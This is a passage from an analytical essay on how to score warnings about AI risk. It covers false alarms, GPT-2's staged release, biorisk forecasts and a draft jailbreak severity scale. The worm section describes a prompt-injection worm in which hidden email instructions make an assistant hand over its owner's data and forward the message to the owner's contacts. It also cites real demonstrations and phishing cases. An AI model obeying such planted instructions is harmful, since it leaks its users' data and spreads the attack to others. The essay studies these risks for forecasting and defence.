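Casualty counts are better evidence than people's own accounts of what they did, though areas with many false alarms may differ from other areas in ways that Simmons and Sutter couldn't measure. False alarms probably do some harm, but less than the fable of the boy who cried wolf suggests.

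Repeated false alarms can make people stop responding to warnings. In Carnation, a town of about 2,000 people below a dam in Washington state, the dam's siren went off by mistake eight times in four years. Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms* reports that the mayor drove to the evacuation site each time and found that nobody else was coming. The article also describes an online experiment in which people spent less on protection when forecasts often gave false alarms, but more when forecasts often missed disasters. Missed disasters also reduce trust in forecasters, since people stop believing their assurances of safety.

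Reducing false alarms can mean missing more real events. US forecasters now give fewer false alarms for tornadoes but also miss more tornadoes, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts to balance false alarms* (Ardid, Dempsey and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a computer forecast could have prevented about 90% of the avoidable losses when Japan's Mount Ontake erupted in 2014 and killed 63 people, but would also have raised 40 false alarms. The researchers chose the forecast's threshold with hindsight and assumed that people would respond to every alarm, though people may stop responding after many false ones.

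Ardid and colleagues suggest presenting such alerts as a raised risk, like forest fire-danger signs, which people don't consider wrong when no fire follows. Roulston and Smith would have forecasters state the probability and leave the decision to the people who know their own costs. A hospital and a sandwich shop could then reasonably respond differently to the same forecast about AI-assisted attacks.

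Warnings about AI are harder to judge than tornado warnings because they come from many people, while a weather service has a record that anyone can check. In 2023, someone who lumped all the forecasters together as "the AI people" might have trusted Amodei less because of something BlackBerry said. It is fairer to keep a separate record for each forecaster.

### GPT-2, the model that OpenAI held back

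The AI industry had already issued one famous warning, which may have been a false alarm. In February 2019 OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 but released only a small version, because it feared that people would use the full one to produce deceptive text. It released larger versions over the following months. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) wrote in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* that the aim was to allow time between releases to study the risks and benefits.

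OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model in November and announced that it had "seen no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had seen some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no examples. Solaiman and colleagues thought media attention had prompted much of this discussion, and that unskilled attackers were a less immediate threat than OpenAI had believed. Readers also found the full model's text only slightly more credible than text from a version half its size, scoring it 6.91 out of 10 compared with 6.72.

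Oren Etzioni, the head of the Allen Institute for AI, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the gradual release but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, replied in effect that the field needed practice, and that if nobody had ever handled a risky release, somebody had to set the first example.

OpenAI might have been right to wait nine months over a 5% chance of serious harm, so the lack of misuse doesn't show that the delay was a mistake. A better objection is that waiting prevented very little. Other developers had released larger language models by the autumn, and OpenAI pointed out that determined people could copy GPT-2 without its help. If attackers can get the same capabilities elsewhere, *L* is close to zero, and even an easy precaution isn't worth taking.

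OpenAI also predicted in August 2019 that the problems of large models would "grow, rather than diminish, over time". This prediction was correct, but the warning about GPT-2 got far more attention. Someone who remembered only that GPT-2 turned out to be harmless would have been badly prepared for the models of 2025.

### Warnings that prevent what they predict

A warning can also fail to come true because people listened to it. Amodei's defenders could say this about his testimony, but an alarmist could make the same excuse for any failed prediction.

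Forecasters can avoid this problem by giving two probabilities, one with the safeguard and one without. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), working with the Forecasting Research Institute, asked for forecasts of this kind in *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*. They asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 "superforecasters" (people who had done very well in forecasting tournaments) how likely it was that people would cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000.

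| Scenario | Median expert's estimate for 2028 |
|---|---|
| No conditions | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory problems | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% |

The safeguards in the last row would remove about nine-tenths of the extra risk, but they are demanding. Companies would have to protect their models against jailbreaks, and the law would have to require firms that make synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the leading models would also have to be closed rather than open-weight. The 0.4% figure therefore doesn't apply if good open-weight models are only a few months behind.

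When a warning gives one forecast with a safeguard and another without it, only one of the two can be scored in any one case. Suppose a forecaster says that a product has a 30% chance of causing serious harm without a filter and a 5% chance with it. The company adds the filter and nothing happens. Her Brier score is 0.05², or 0.0025. She would have got the same score if she had put the risk without the filter at 90%, so we can't tell from one case whether she exaggerated that risk.

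Twenty cases could test her warning. If ten companies add the filter and ten don't, her 30% estimate implies that about three of the unprotected products will cause serious harm. If the estimate is right, the chance that none does is only 2.8% (0.7¹⁰), so that result would mean she was either unlucky or too pessimistic. The comparison works best if the two groups are otherwise similar. Companies with the most dangerous products may be the first to add filters, which would make the filters look less effective than they are.

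Researchers can also switch off a model's safeguards to test what it does without them, as Hong and colleagues did, but this can't show whether anyone would attempt an attack.

### Errors in both directions

We can't learn much about a 0.3% risk of an epidemic by waiting to see whether one happens. But Williams and colleagues also asked when AI would reach the capabilities in their scenarios, and one of those forecasts could be checked almost immediately. Most participants didn't expect AI to match the top team of virologists until after 2030. When the researchers tested this with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, they found that OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025. Most participants' forecasts were therefore at least five years too late, although people like them are often accused of exaggerating the danger.

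Other forecasts about the same subject were wrong in the opposite direction. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 people to predict how many novices would complete the core tasks in Hong's laboratory trial.

| Group | Predicted success without AI | Predicted success with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
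| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists knew the most about the work but made the worst predictions, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard it was to learn. There were only 17 of them, so their poor result may be partly chance. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that experts and superforecasters did about equally well overall on 38 questions from an earlier tournament, all settled by mid-2025.

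So forecasters underestimated how well AI would do on a written test and overestimated how useful it would be in the laboratory. Adjusting every forecast down for hype, or up for complacency, would have made one of these errors worse. Before adjusting a forecast, a reader needs to know whether it is about what a model knows or what people manage to do with it.

In the first of the two surveys, the median expert thought the risk would be five times higher once AI matched the virologists. AI had done that by the time of the second survey, yet the median forecaster again put the risk at about 0.3%. The panels were different and the questions weren't identical, so this doesn't prove that anyone was inconsistent. But people may be less alarmed by a result when it arrives than they said they would be. Forecasters should write down in advance what would change their minds, and reread it later.

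The trial changed some people's estimates of the risk. When Parry and colleagues asked 65 people again after the results, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The median estimate fell to 0.2%. The respondents said they would put the risk at about 0.7% if a later trial found that AI made success five times as likely.

### Rewriting a forecast about a worm

In August 2026, Daniel Miessler, who compiles *AI Hacking Incidents*, made a forecast that is still unresolved. He wrote in *I'm Worried About a Prompt Injection Worm* (Miessler, 2026) that such a worm was one form "the first big AI hack could take". A worm is an attack that copies itself from one victim to the next. In his scenario, attackers spend months collecting email addresses and other ways to reach people. They wait until most of those people have AI reading their messages, which he expects in late 2026 or early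 2027. He thinks open-weight models will by then be as good as GPT-6 or Claude Fable 5. The attackers then send a message with hidden instructions that make an assistant hand over its owner's data and forward the message to the owner's contacts.

A worm that would have died out can spread widely once more people use assistants. Suppose each victim has 200 contacts, 20% of them have an assistant that reads their email, and the hidden instructions work on 2% of those assistants. Each victim then infects 0.8 others on average (200 × 0.2 × 0.02), and the worm soon dies out. If the share with assistants doubles to 40% and the attack stays the same, each victim infects 1.6 others on average, and the tenth round alone adds about 110 new victims for each original one.

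Defences work the same way. Trajectory Labs tried 720 injections against Anthropic's newest models in auto mode, and all of them failed, which suggests a success rate below about 0.4%. At that rate, the worm would die out even if all 200 contacts had an assistant. But many email assistants are probably easier to fool.

Miessler gives a clear mechanism and a rough period, which is more than most of the warnings of 2023 did. But he gives no probability, and a claim that something "could" happen can't turn out false. "Big" is also open to argument, since some people would say that the first big AI hack has already happened. His forecast could be rewritten like this:

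| Part | Miessler's version | A version that can be scored |
|---|---|---|
| Event | A prompt injection worm | Hidden instructions that copy themselves between AI assistants without the attacker sending each copy |
| Threshold | "Big" | Data stolen from at least 100 organisations that hadn't agreed to a test |
| Date | Soon after late 2026 or early 2027 | By 31 December 2027 |
| Probability | None | 15% |
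| Who decides | Nobody named | An AI provider, a government agency or two independent security companies, by 30 June 2028 |

The extra six months allow for what Miessler calls the quiet version, in which attackers use stolen passwords discreetly instead of publishing everything at once. Investigators might not discover such an attack until long afterward. If they never do, a correct forecast will be marked wrong.

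The 15% is a judgement with some basis. In March 2024, researchers demonstrated a worm of this kind, called Morris II, against AI email assistants (Schneier's *LLM Prompt Injection Worm* reproduced their summary). IBM's *Researchers develop malicious AI 'worm' targeting generative AI systems* noted that the researchers hadn't tried it on a publicly available assistant and that nobody had seen it in a real attack. About 33 months have passed since the demonstration without a known attack on the scale in the table. If we start by treating every possible rate of attack as equally plausible, the chance of one in the next 13 months is 13/(33 + 13), or 28%. That starting point gives too much weight to very high rates, and the threshold of 100 organisations is demanding, so a lower figure seems reasonable, though not much lower, because the use of assistants is spreading.

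Some early signs have appeared. *Context Collapse, Part 3* (Måløy, 2026), published in July 2026 after 144 days of coordination with Microsoft, showed that hidden instructions in a document could get Microsoft's Copilot for Word to copy them into new documents, which then carried them further. In August, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that criminals were developing tools for hijacking AI agents. In October, *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) described phishing emails, found by the security company Barracuda, that contained hidden instructions for any AI assistant that read them.

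These emails show that criminals are trying prompt injection on real people, which was long in doubt. The next sign to look for is a copy of such an email that one victim's assistant has sent to another victim, even if only a few people are affected. If that is three times as likely when the big worm is coming as when it isn't, seeing it should raise the probability of the worm from 15% to about 35%.

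Safeguards may also prevent what this forecast predicts. In September, OpenAI disclosed that GPT-Red, an internal system that attacks the company's own models, had found prompt injections that copied themselves between agents. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) reports that this happened only in simulations, and that OpenAI plans to train future models to resist it. The forecast therefore needs two probabilities, for example 8% if the main email assistants ask their users before sending anything and 25% if they don't. With a 60% chance that they will ask, the weighted average is about 15%.

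Willison could rewrite his disaster forecast in the same way, by saying how much money must be lost and who decides whether a hidden instruction caused the loss.

### Grading jailbreaks

In 2023 every new jailbreak looked worrying, and there was no agreed way to rate how serious each one was. In 2026 Anthropic published a draft scale for jailbreaks that help with hacking, from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below.

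The grade comes from adding up four scores:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have.
- Breadth is how many different targets or kinds of attack it works for.
- Ease of weaponisation is how little effort it takes to turn the jailbreak into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could get hold of it.

A jailbreak with zero capability gain gets a grade of zero, however famous or easy it is. Assessors can raise a grade if they think the formula understates the danger, but they can't lower it.

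Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbreak had got a model to find the flaw before anyone else could, it would have been severe. A jailbreak that gets a model to find it today scores zero, because every scanner can detect it. The model does the same thing in both cases, but attackers' other tools have improved.

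This grading would have sorted the warnings of 2023 quite well. Zou's strings would have scored high on breadth and discoverability, because they worked on many requests and several companies' models, and anyone could read about them. But those models could do little to help a competent hacker, so the overall grade would probably have been 0 or 1, which would have given reporters a reason to write a calmer story. By late 2025, attackers could get a model to do most of the work of a spying campaign simply by claiming to be security testers. That trick deserved a grade near the top, although it was no cleverer than the role-play of 2023.

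The scale has some gaps. Anthropic scores capability gain mainly by how much a jailbreak helps experts, so one that gave a beginner like FunkSec's programmer a working weapon might get too low a grade. The draft covers only hacking, so it wouldn't have graded the fake pictures of Taylor Swift or a guide to making a biological virus, and Anthropic leaves ordinary fraud outside the safeguards the scale is meant to go with. It also wouldn't have helped with harm that needed no jailbreak, such as most of the harm from Grok. A company that grades jailbreaks of its own model has a reason to be lenient with the four scores, even if it can't lower the total afterwards.

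A grade also applies only to the model tested, whereas the worry in 2023 was about later models. The same jailbreak might score 0 on this year's model and 3 on next year's. Companies could keep a fixed set of old jailbreaks, try them on each new model and publish the grades. If a jailbreak that had scored 0 for two years then scored 2, that would be a much better reason for a warning than another jailbreak that scored 0.
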